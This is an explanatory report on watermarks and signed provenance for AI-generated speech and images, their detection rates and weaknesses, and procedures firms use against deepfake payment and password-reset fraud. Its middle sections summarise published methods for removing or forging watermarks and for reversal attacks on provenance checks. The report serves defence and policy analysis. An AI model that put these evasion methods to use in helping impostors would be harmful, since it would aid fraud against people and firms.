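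Google's SynthID marks several kinds of media. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes its image version as a trained network that writes a string of bits into the finished picture. Software can mark video frames the same way. Pixel Seal, a similar Meta system, writes 256 bits. Its detector reads them back and counts how many match the expected string. An unmarked picture should match on about half, so the researchers counted a mark as present when more than 75% matched. If each bit read from an unmarked picture were an independent coin toss, the picture would reach 75% less than once in a quadrillion tries.

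Each detector normally finds only its own kind of mark. Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, trained a general detector on six kinds of audio watermark and tested it on three others. It correctly classified 53% of the clips in one test set and 58% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone with a suspicious voice message would therefore have to try one company's detector after another, and some companies keep theirs private.

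### Phone lines, noise and short clips

Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, measured how well marks survive on 1,000 speech clips of up to ten seconds. The table shows the share of marked clips each detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. WavMark is an older watermark, and the last column shows results for a new one from the same study.

| What happened to the sound | AudioSeal | WavMark | New watermark |
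|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Opus compression at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Loss of everything above 4 kHz | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| Four neural codecs | 0.9–2.2% | 0.2–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |

The marks survived Opus, a codec that many internet calls use, because it kept enough of the original sound. A neural codec rebuilds the speech from a much shorter description, which may leave out a faint added signal. Flagging clips at random would score 1% in this test, so the two established watermarks had effectively disappeared after those four codecs. The new one did much better, partly because its training included two of the four, but room echo nearly defeated it. *DuraMark* (2026) also found that existing speech watermarks mostly survived noise and Opus but often failed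 after neural processing.

An ordinary phone connection is therefore not the main obstacle for AudioSeal, but a speakerphone in an echoing room might be. A real call can also combine several of these distortions, while most of the tests applied them one at a time.

Distortion can also cause false alarms. When San Roman and colleagues applied a strong filter that removed low frequencies, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82% of marked clips but also 60% of unmarked ones, even at the threshold that gave the best accuracy. The table doesn't show this problem because it fixes the false alarm rate at 1% for every kind of distortion, which can require a different threshold for each. A checker on someone's phone has to use one threshold, without information about how the recording was distorted.

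Short clips leave less room for the mark. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested clips of one to two seconds and counted a clip as marked if at least seven of eight hidden bits matched. A combined score for missed marks and false alarms averaged 99.6%. That is a good result, but an eight-bit code is risky for general use. Of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, nine match on seven bits or more, so random bits would pass 3.5% of the time. A 16-bit code with one error allowed would pass 0.03% of the time, but it needs more speech or a stronger mark. A receiver should put little weight on a detector's result for a message as short as "Call me back".

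### What a result tells the receiver

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 suspicious voice messages for watermarks, under these assumptions:

- 10% of the messages are fake.
- 90% of the fakers use tools that add no mark.
- The detector finds 95% of marks.
- It wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages.

Of the 1,000 fakes, 100 carry a mark and the detector finds 95. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 genuine messages. That makes 185 flagged messages, of which 95, or 51%, are fake. Of the 9,815 messages without a finding, 905 are fake, or 9.2%. Finding no mark has lowered the chance of a fake only from 10% to about 9%. (If the detector also flags 1% of the unmarked fakes, the two figures become 54% and 9.1%.)

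The answer changes a great deal with the share of fakers who use tools that add a mark:

| Fakers using tools that add a mark | Chance of a fake if the detector finds a mark | Chance of a fake if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 84% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6% |

A better detector would only make a finding more reliable. If it flagged 0.1% of genuine messages instead of 1%, a finding in the first row would mean a 91% chance of a fake. A message without a finding would still have a 9.1% chance of being fake, because that depends on which tools the fakers pick.

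Someone faking a voice has little reason to choose a speech generator that watermarks its output. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) point out in *NeuMark-Native* that most speech watermarks are added in a separate step after the speech is generated, which a user can skip. Their system adds the mark earlier, while the speech is still in compressed form. But it leaves the underlying speech model unchanged, so someone running a private copy could presumably skip the marking there too.

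Correctly detecting a watermark shows only that an AI tool was involved. A genuine message may have one too, for example if a ministry uses an artificial narrator. The sensible response to an urgent message, with or without a watermark, is to contact the supposed sender through a separate channel.

### Marking the genuine caller

A mark is more informative when the genuine party adds it. CallShield, by Rabhi and colleagues, hides the answer to a nonce in the caller's speech. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mark that depends on the movement of the caller's mouth.

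During the call, the caller's phone plays tones at about 20 kHz, which most people can't hear, and records the tones' reflections from the caller's moving lips, jaw and cheeks. It turns the reflections into a watermark and adds it to the outgoing speech. Software on the other phone checks for a watermark that matches the words. The processing adds less than 0.2 seconds of delay.

The researchers recorded 22 speakers on eight smartphones. During training, the detector accepted 93% of genuine clips and about 1% of fakes without the ultrasound. If those rates held on real calls and every genuine caller used the app, a missing mark would raise the chance of a fake from 10% to 61%, and finding one would lower it to 0.1%. Both results would be useful, unlike with a mark on AI speech.

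Fakes paired with ultrasound from another person speaking the same sentence got through 30% to 37% of the time. The researchers expect live voice conversion, in which an impostor speaks the words, to be too slow to match the mouth movements. But the fastest converter they timed took 36 milliseconds, and Zero-VC, described earlier, is much faster.

The third problem is that both people need the same app, and the prototype works on internet calls, not the ordinary phone network. Until most of a person's contacts have the app, a missing mark will usually mean only that the caller doesn't have it.

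### Removing and forging marks

Attackers can also attack the watermark itself. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine published audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion at 109 settings, and none survived them all. The distortions included playing a recording aloud and re-recording it, which people do every day without meaning to remove a watermark. Wen and colleagues add that a company can't repair a watermark once it is in use.

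Attackers can remove a watermark more effectively if they have a copy of its detector. When San Roman and colleagues gave an attacker the detector for AudioSeal, the attack raised the detector's error rate by around 80% and left the sound quality high. Attackers without a copy got much weaker results, even when they degraded the sound noticeably. The researchers therefore advise companies to keep the detector private.

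That advice conflicts with receivers' need for a detector that anyone can use. A company can offer the detector as an online service without releasing the software. But *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study from January 2026, warns that people can learn how a watermark works by sending many files to a public detector. It recommends precautions such as using several watermarks or separate keys.

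Forgery means adding a mark to something that should not have one. A forged AI mark can discredit a genuine recording, for example one that embarrasses a politician. According to the Microsoft study, moving a mark from one file to another is difficult but not impossible.

A forged mark of a genuine caller is worse, because it lets an impostor pass as genuine. In Hao and colleagues' tests, attackers who could only query the detector succeeded less than 5% of the time. Attackers with a full copy of the software succeeded almost every time if they could change the sound enough, though their calculations took too long for a live conversation. Since the detector has to run on every user's phone, a determined attacker could probably get a copy. He might also avoid the delay by preparing a few sentences before the call.

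### The argument that no watermark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that these failures are not just a matter of poor design. They call a watermark strong if nobody with ordinary computing power can remove it without clearly spoiling the content. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as compression. They argue that strong watermarks are impossible:

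1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that he can tell whether a changed output answers the original request as well as the marked one did.
2. He can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the quality. By making enough of them, he can get from one good output to practically any other.
3. A usable detector rarely flags content from other sources, so marked outputs are only a small part of all the good ones.
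4. If he keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality, he ends up with a good output that no longer depends on the one he started with. It is therefore very unlikely to carry the mark.

If the detector's false alarm rate is 1%, the final output has no detectable mark about 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even to know which watermark was used. Points 1 and 2 are assumptions, and point 3 must hold for the watermark to be useful.

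On point 1, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker without a reliable judge can ask the marked AI model itself, because judging an output should be no harder than producing it. On point 2, a request with only one good answer leaves the attacker nothing to change, but they argue that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because the generator needs several good outputs to choose from. In their experiments, the attack removed three text watermarks, and GPT-4 rated the resulting text only slightly lower in quality.

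Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them much too favourable to the attacker. Even after up to 1,000 successive changes to a text, AI models could tell which of two originals it came from in all 4,555 tests, so the changed texts still carried traces of their originals. The best automatic judge of quality matched human judgments only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% once people had confirmed that the quality was intact.

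These results show that the general attack was inefficient in 2025, but they don't refute the argument. A text can keep enough of its structure for a model to recognise the original after the watermark is gone. Better AI judges would also help the attacker, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. A 10% success rate is low for a single attempt, but a criminal may be able to try again and check each result.

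Neither experiment used speech. A scam message has to keep its words and the voice of the victim's relative, so it has fewer acceptable versions than an essay, although timing and intonation can still vary. The dispute matters little for most impostors anyway, because it concerns an attacker who has no comparable generator without a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that an attacker with a comparable model could ignore the marked output and produce a new one, and impostors who clone voices already have such a model.

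### Joining the watermark to a signed record

The Microsoft study describes "reversal" attacks, which exploit trust in a single check by making genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone can use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photo. The tool correctly records that it used AI, and a crude checker then labels the whole picture as AI-generated. A fake can also acquire a false record that a camera took it, as Buchanan's image did.

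The study proposes a watermark that carries a number pointing to a stored copy of the file's manifest. If someone strips the manifest, a checker can read the number, fetch the copy and compare its hash with the file. The copy can also show which part of the news photo changed, so a viewer can see that the edit was trivial.

The researchers listed 60 combinations of results from the manifest, the watermark and a fingerprint, which is a code for finding similar files in a database. Twenty of them justified high confidence, and all 20 came down to two situations:

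- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and its hash matches the file.

The second situation helps when a website has removed the manifest but left the picture or sound unchanged. It doesn't help with the minister's video if a messaging app has compressed it again, because the hash no longer matches. The study classes that result as low confidence and advises public checkers to show only high-confidence results. Speech from a phone call would fail for the same reason. High confidence also requires a secure online service to create and sign the media, which rules out an ordinary offline camera. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but these limits are stated openly in the study.

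*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026) shows that an image's signed manifest and its watermark can contradict each other when nobody checks them together. The researchers generated 500 images, added Pixel Seal watermarks, and signed the images with manifests that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. Every image then had a valid signature and a watermark that identified it as AI-generated. This didn't require breaking any cryptography, because the rules let a signer leave out where the image came from.

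| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What a careful checker should report |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing known about the origin |
| No | Yes | Probably from an AI tool |
| Yes | No | What the manifest says, and who signed it |
| Yes, and it mentions AI | Yes | AI-generated, and both sources agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Yes | A contradiction that needs explaining |

A check that read both signals classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including cropped and compressed copies. But the test used only one watermark, and nobody tried to remove it. The researchers also signed the images with their own certificate, which is not on C2PA's trust list. Still, the check is simple, and public checkers should include it. A contradiction between the signals is a good reason to look for another source, but it doesn't prove fraud, because the watermark detector can flag a genuine photo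 by mistake.

### What the law asks of generators

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them, as far as technically feasible. According to the Microsoft study, the requirement was due to apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The study describes California's AI Transparency Act as a series of steps. It gives the schedule as it stood in January 2026, when the state was still amending the law:

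- **August 2026:** Providers of generative AI have to put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, with the provider's name, the system version and the date. They also have to offer a visible label and a public detection tool.
- **January 2027:** Large online platforms have to look for provenance data, preserve it where feasible and show it to users. Sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required disclosures.
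- **January 2028:** Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California have to let users add provenance data to what they record.

California requires the disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. The Microsoft study doubts that current technology can do this, and the removal results support that doubt. It also warns that the duty on platforms could lead them to display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, next to signed records.

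These duties fall on companies, and a criminal can avoid them by running an open model on his own computer. The rule for hosting sites comes closest to dealing with this, since it could make unmarked models harder to find. But it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and a site outside California may ignore it. China also forbids users from deleting or hiding the labels on AI content, but someone already committing fraud is unlikely to obey.

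The laws may still help catch careless fraudsters who use a commercial voice service. If they raised the share of fakers using tools that add a mark from 10% to 50%, finding no mark would lower the chance of a fake from 10% to 5.6%. Most of the undetected fakers would then be those who had chosen their tools carefully.

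## Approving a payment or a password reset

Finance clerks and help-desk workers usually have to decide while the caller waits, so they have little time to look for a signed record or a watermark. But a firm can impose rules that a family can't, such as a spending limit, a waiting period or a second person's approval. An impostor who has convinced one employee still has to get past these rules.

### How Arup lost $25.6 million

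In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain. The email invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*. Dezeen reports that he was suspicious at first, but the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. In *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, Chen and Magramo quote a police superintendent who said that everyone the employee saw was fake.

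The impostors had made the video in advance from public recordings. The "chief financial officer" gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Within about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

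According to HKFP (2024), the police said that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim, so the case doesn't show that a live fake can hold a conversation. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording, as would a request to turn the head, which the Hong Kong police recommend. The Standard reports that the gang also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with staff. These may have seemed to confirm the meeting, but they came from the same gang as every face on the screen.

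If the employee had contacted head office before the first transfer instead of afterward, Arup might have lost nothing. It is unclear from the government's account whether anyone else had to approve the payments, so we can't tell whether a second approver would have helped.

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), because the criminals had not broken into any of the firm's systems. Out of curiosity, he later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing.

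In a similar fraud in May 2024, an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about $510,000). These were two of only three deepfake fraud cases reported to the Hong Kong police since they began counting in 2023, so such frauds were either rare at the time or seldom reported. Greig thinks they happen more often than people realise.

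### The Ferrari call

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender used an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition and asked for "utmost discretion". In a phone call, a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent then asked for help with a currency transaction. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) bases this account on the messages and on people familiar with the episode.

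The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The question was a good one because its answer was recent and private. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits it with preventing what could have been a major loss, but the executive was already suspicious when he asked. The case shows that a personal question can confirm a suspicion, but not how often an unsuspecting employee would think to ask one, or how many junior employees would dare to question the chief executive. Firms should therefore make the check routine, so that employees can ask without accusing the boss of being fake.

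Knowing a person's voice is not enough protection either. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) mentions a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who had spoken to an executive before, but still approved a $35 million transfer for a caller using a clone of the executive's voice.

### A reset for anyone who asked

The cleaning-products company Clorox suffered a damaging cyberattack in August 2023. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, and described in its complaint how the attack began:

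1. The attacker phoned the help desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password.
2. The help-desk worker gave out the password without checking who was calling.
3. The attacker also got the help desk to reset the employee's second login step, the one meant to protect the account if somebody steals the password.
4. The attacker then obtained access to the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security.

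Clorox put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and was responsible for its own security. If Clorox's complaint is accurate, the attacker didn't need a cloned voice, so a deepfake detector wouldn't have helped. A call to the employee's number on file would probably have stopped the attack at step 2.

A wrongful reset can do more damage than a wrongful payment, because it gives the attacker access to everything the employee can reach. It can also replace the safeguards that would have kept the attacker out.

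### The procedure

*Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication* is a guide for banks that the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, wrote with the American Bankers Association and the Better Identity Coalition. Benda dates it to February 2026, and ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reports its release in March. The guide sorts ten tactics into three groups: impersonation with deepfakes, invented identities, and AI agents that automate fraud and account takeovers. According to the Better Identity Coalition, it sets out steps for institutions at every level of sophistication, because small ones have fewer resources than large ones.

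Other firms face the same three threats. A fake boss may ask for a payment, a supplier may not exist, and an automated caller may keep ringing the help desk until somebody gives in. A firm could handle all of these in the following order:

1. **Classify the request by what it could cost.** The caller's manner and apparent rank should make no difference. Related requests count together, since Arup's 15 transfers averaged only $1.7 million each.
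2. **Pause.** The employee ends the call and promises an answer later. Jagtiani and colleagues cite cases in which the victim sent money within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact, so even an hour's wait takes away much of the pressure.
3. **Confirm over a separate channel.** The employee calls a number from the staff directory or a signed contract and asks the person who answers what they requested, without supplying the details.
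4. **Get a second approval.** The second approver should be somebody who was not on the original call, and should contact the requester independently.
5. **Use a key.** If the person making the request has a passkey or hardware key, they approve the request with it.
6. **Apply limits and delays.** The system caps how much can go to new accounts in a week and holds large payments for a day. After a reset, it blocks payments and changes to other accounts for a day.
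7. **Record the outcome.** The record should include the number called, who confirmed the request, who approved it and how long it took. It should also include refused requests, and staff should warn colleagues about those at once. The Standard reports that the gang told other Arup employees to attend the meeting too, so a warning from one of them might have reached the victim.

Most requests don't need all seven steps. A firm might divide them like this:

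| Request | Checks |
|---|---|
| Usual supplier, usual amount, same account | Normal approval |
| New supplier or changed bank details | Callback, second approver, one-day hold |
| Large or confidential payment for an executive | Callback, second approver, the executive's own key, one-day hold |
| Reset of an ordinary account | Callback to the number on file, or a visit to the help desk |
| Reset for an administrator or someone who approves payments | A visit in person or a callback plus the manager's confirmation, second help-desk worker, limited access for a day |

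A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request. The Arup employee believed the story for about a week, so a one-day hold on each transfer would have achieved little if only he could cancel it. The system should send the details of a held payment to the second approver and to the supposed requester at an address already on file.

Jagtiani and colleagues argue for deliberately slowing down risky payments. They note that in Britain, losses from payments that victims were tricked into making fell 2% in 2024 and the number of cases fell 20%, after banks had invested in stopping such payments before the money moved. The average loss per case therefore rose by more than a fifth. The investment may have helped, but the figures don't establish that it caused either fall.

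### Passkeys and lost keys

A passkey is a private key that stays on a person's phone or computer, or is synced between their devices. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same job. When the person logs in, the website sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with the website's address. If an impostor lures the person to a look-alike site, the signature covers the wrong address, so it doesn't work on the real site. Codes sent by text message lack this protection, and ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, recommends replacing them on financial and administrator accounts.

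Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition told Biometric Update that deepfakes can't yet spoof public key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures and passkeys. He is right, but a passkey protects only the step that uses it. At Arup, the employee who sent the money was genuine and would have passed any login check. A key would have helped if the payment system had shown the chief financial officer the amount and the receiving account, then required a signature made with the officer's key.

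Employees lose keys, and an impostor can claim to have lost one. ISACA advises firms to design a recovery process before they hand out keys. The simplest is to give each employee two keys and ask them to keep the spare at home or in an office safe. Someone who has lost both should come in person or, if that is impossible, get limited access until two people who know them confirm the loss over separate channels.

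A digital driving licence could help remote employees prove who they are, but it would not show that they still work for the firm. The coalition says government bodies are the only authoritative issuers of identity documents in the US, but that digital versions are still scarce. It represents companies that want to use them.

### When two checks amount to one

Suppose a firm gives callers a liveness test and then calls them back. The test misses 2.8% of attacks, as in the Brno sessions, and the callback misses 1%, a figure chosen for illustration. If the failures are independent, both checks fail in 0.028 × 0.01 = 0.00028 of attacks, so about three fraudulent requests in 10,000 would get through.

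If the two checks are independent, an attack that beats one is no more likely than any other attack to beat the second. But a gang that can make a good live fake may also be better at taking over a phone number. In the worst case, every attack that beats the callback also beats the liveness test, and the combined failure rate is 1%, the same as for the callback alone.

The rate can rise well above 1% if the impostor controls the channel. Suppose he sends the clerk a number to call for confirmation and a link to a fake "identity check" page that always reports a pass. If the clerk uses both in 5% of attacks, the failure rate is 5% + 95% × 0.028%, or about 5.03%.

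Both checks also depend on the clerk who carries them out. If an attacker posing as a superior persuades the clerk to skip them in 20% of attacks, about 20.02% of attacks get through.

| Situation | Fraudulent requests that pass, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The two checks fail independently | 3 |
| Every attack that beats the callback also beats the liveness test | 100 |
| Impostor supplies the link and the number in 5% of attacks | 503 |
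| Clerk skips both checks in 20% of attacks | 2,002 |

A better liveness test would barely change the last two rows. Even if it caught every fake, the last figure would fall from 2,002 to 2,000. The firm would gain much more by making the checks hard to skip.

A second approver can help a great deal, but only if they make their own check. One who accepts the clerk's word that "I've just spoken to her" will approve nearly everything the clerk approves. If an impostor could talk the clerk out of checking in 20% of attacks, and the second approver in 20%, and these failures are independent, both would skip their checks in 4% of attacks. The two should also check through different routes, such as a desk phone and a company messaging account, because two calls to one hijacked number will both reach the impostor.

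RSM, a consultancy, recommends building dual approval and callbacks into the payment system, so that they depend less on anyone's judgment. A system that sends its own request to the executive's registered device is much harder to bypass by persuading the clerk than a box the clerk can tick without calling anyone.

Software checks can fail together too. Jagtiani and colleagues point to Zillow, a US property company that bought houses using several models trained on the same data. When the market changed in 2021, the models all overestimated prices. A voice detector and a payment-risk score that learned from the same past frauds could both miss a new kind of fraud. The researchers sensibly suggest that a firm bring in a person whenever its systems disagree, but this won't catch an attack that all of them miss.

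### What the checks cost

Staff time is the smallest cost of checking payments. If 40 requests a month each take 20 minutes of staff time for a callback and a second approver, that is 160 hours a year, or $16,000 at $100 an hour. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss the size of the trading company's every 32 years, or one the size of Arup's every 1,600 years. Password resets are far more common and mostly involve ordinary accounts, so the checks for them in the table above are lighter.

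Delay does more harm when a deal has a real deadline. If 5% of genuine requesters can't be reached the same day, two of the 40 payments each month will wait until the next day. A firm can reduce this by naming deputies and asking executives to announce urgent payments in advance. It should not make an exception for urgent requests, because impostors nearly always claim to be in a hurry.

The hardest problem to control is the pressure to make an exception for a superior. In *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease* (Goldman, 2025), Aviad Mizrachi, whose company sells login software, says a convincing voice can persuade someone to bypass normal procedures even with every authentication tool in place. Executives can help by stating in writing that nobody will be punished for delaying a payment, and by accepting the check themselves without complaint. A firm could also run drills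 in which a real executive asks for an exception and the clerk has to refuse.

The impostors in both the Arup and Ferrari cases said the transaction was secret, which gives an employee a reason not to consult anyone. Real acquisitions are secret too, so the firm should choose in advance two or three people who may know about any confidential payment. That way, no employee has to decide alone.

At the Brno rate, a liveness test would wrongly fail about four of the 40 requests each month, and the callback would have to settle those. A genuine employee who is abroad and has lost both phone and laptop may fail the callback as well. The help desk can give this person a temporary account with email but no access to payments or other people's accounts. This limits the damage from an impostor, who could still send convincing emails to colleagues.

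### Signed recordings and watermarks

A signed recording or a watermark usually comes too late to stop a payment. The Arup employee saw the fake colleagues in a meeting window, so he had no signed file to check. A watermark detector would have helped only if the gang had used a tool that adds watermarks.

A signature is more useful when an executive sends a recorded instruction. If the firm's own key signed the file, a stranger probably didn't make it, but the clerk should still call back in case the instruction is old.

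Marks can help more in the investigation afterwards. If a clip carries a watermark from a commercial voice service, the police would know which company to ask about the customer who made it. A signed record might show which device or program produced an attachment. Staff should save the original files, not just screenshots. The firm should also keep any recordings of its video meetings, although the meeting software may have weakened any watermark.

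The firm's own log may be more valuable than any of these. If each approver signs the amount, the receiving account and the time with their own key, investigators can see who approved what, and a dishonest employee can't easily blame a deepfake. The log doesn't guarantee that the firm will recover its money. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 22% of organisations got back at least three quarters of what they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before.
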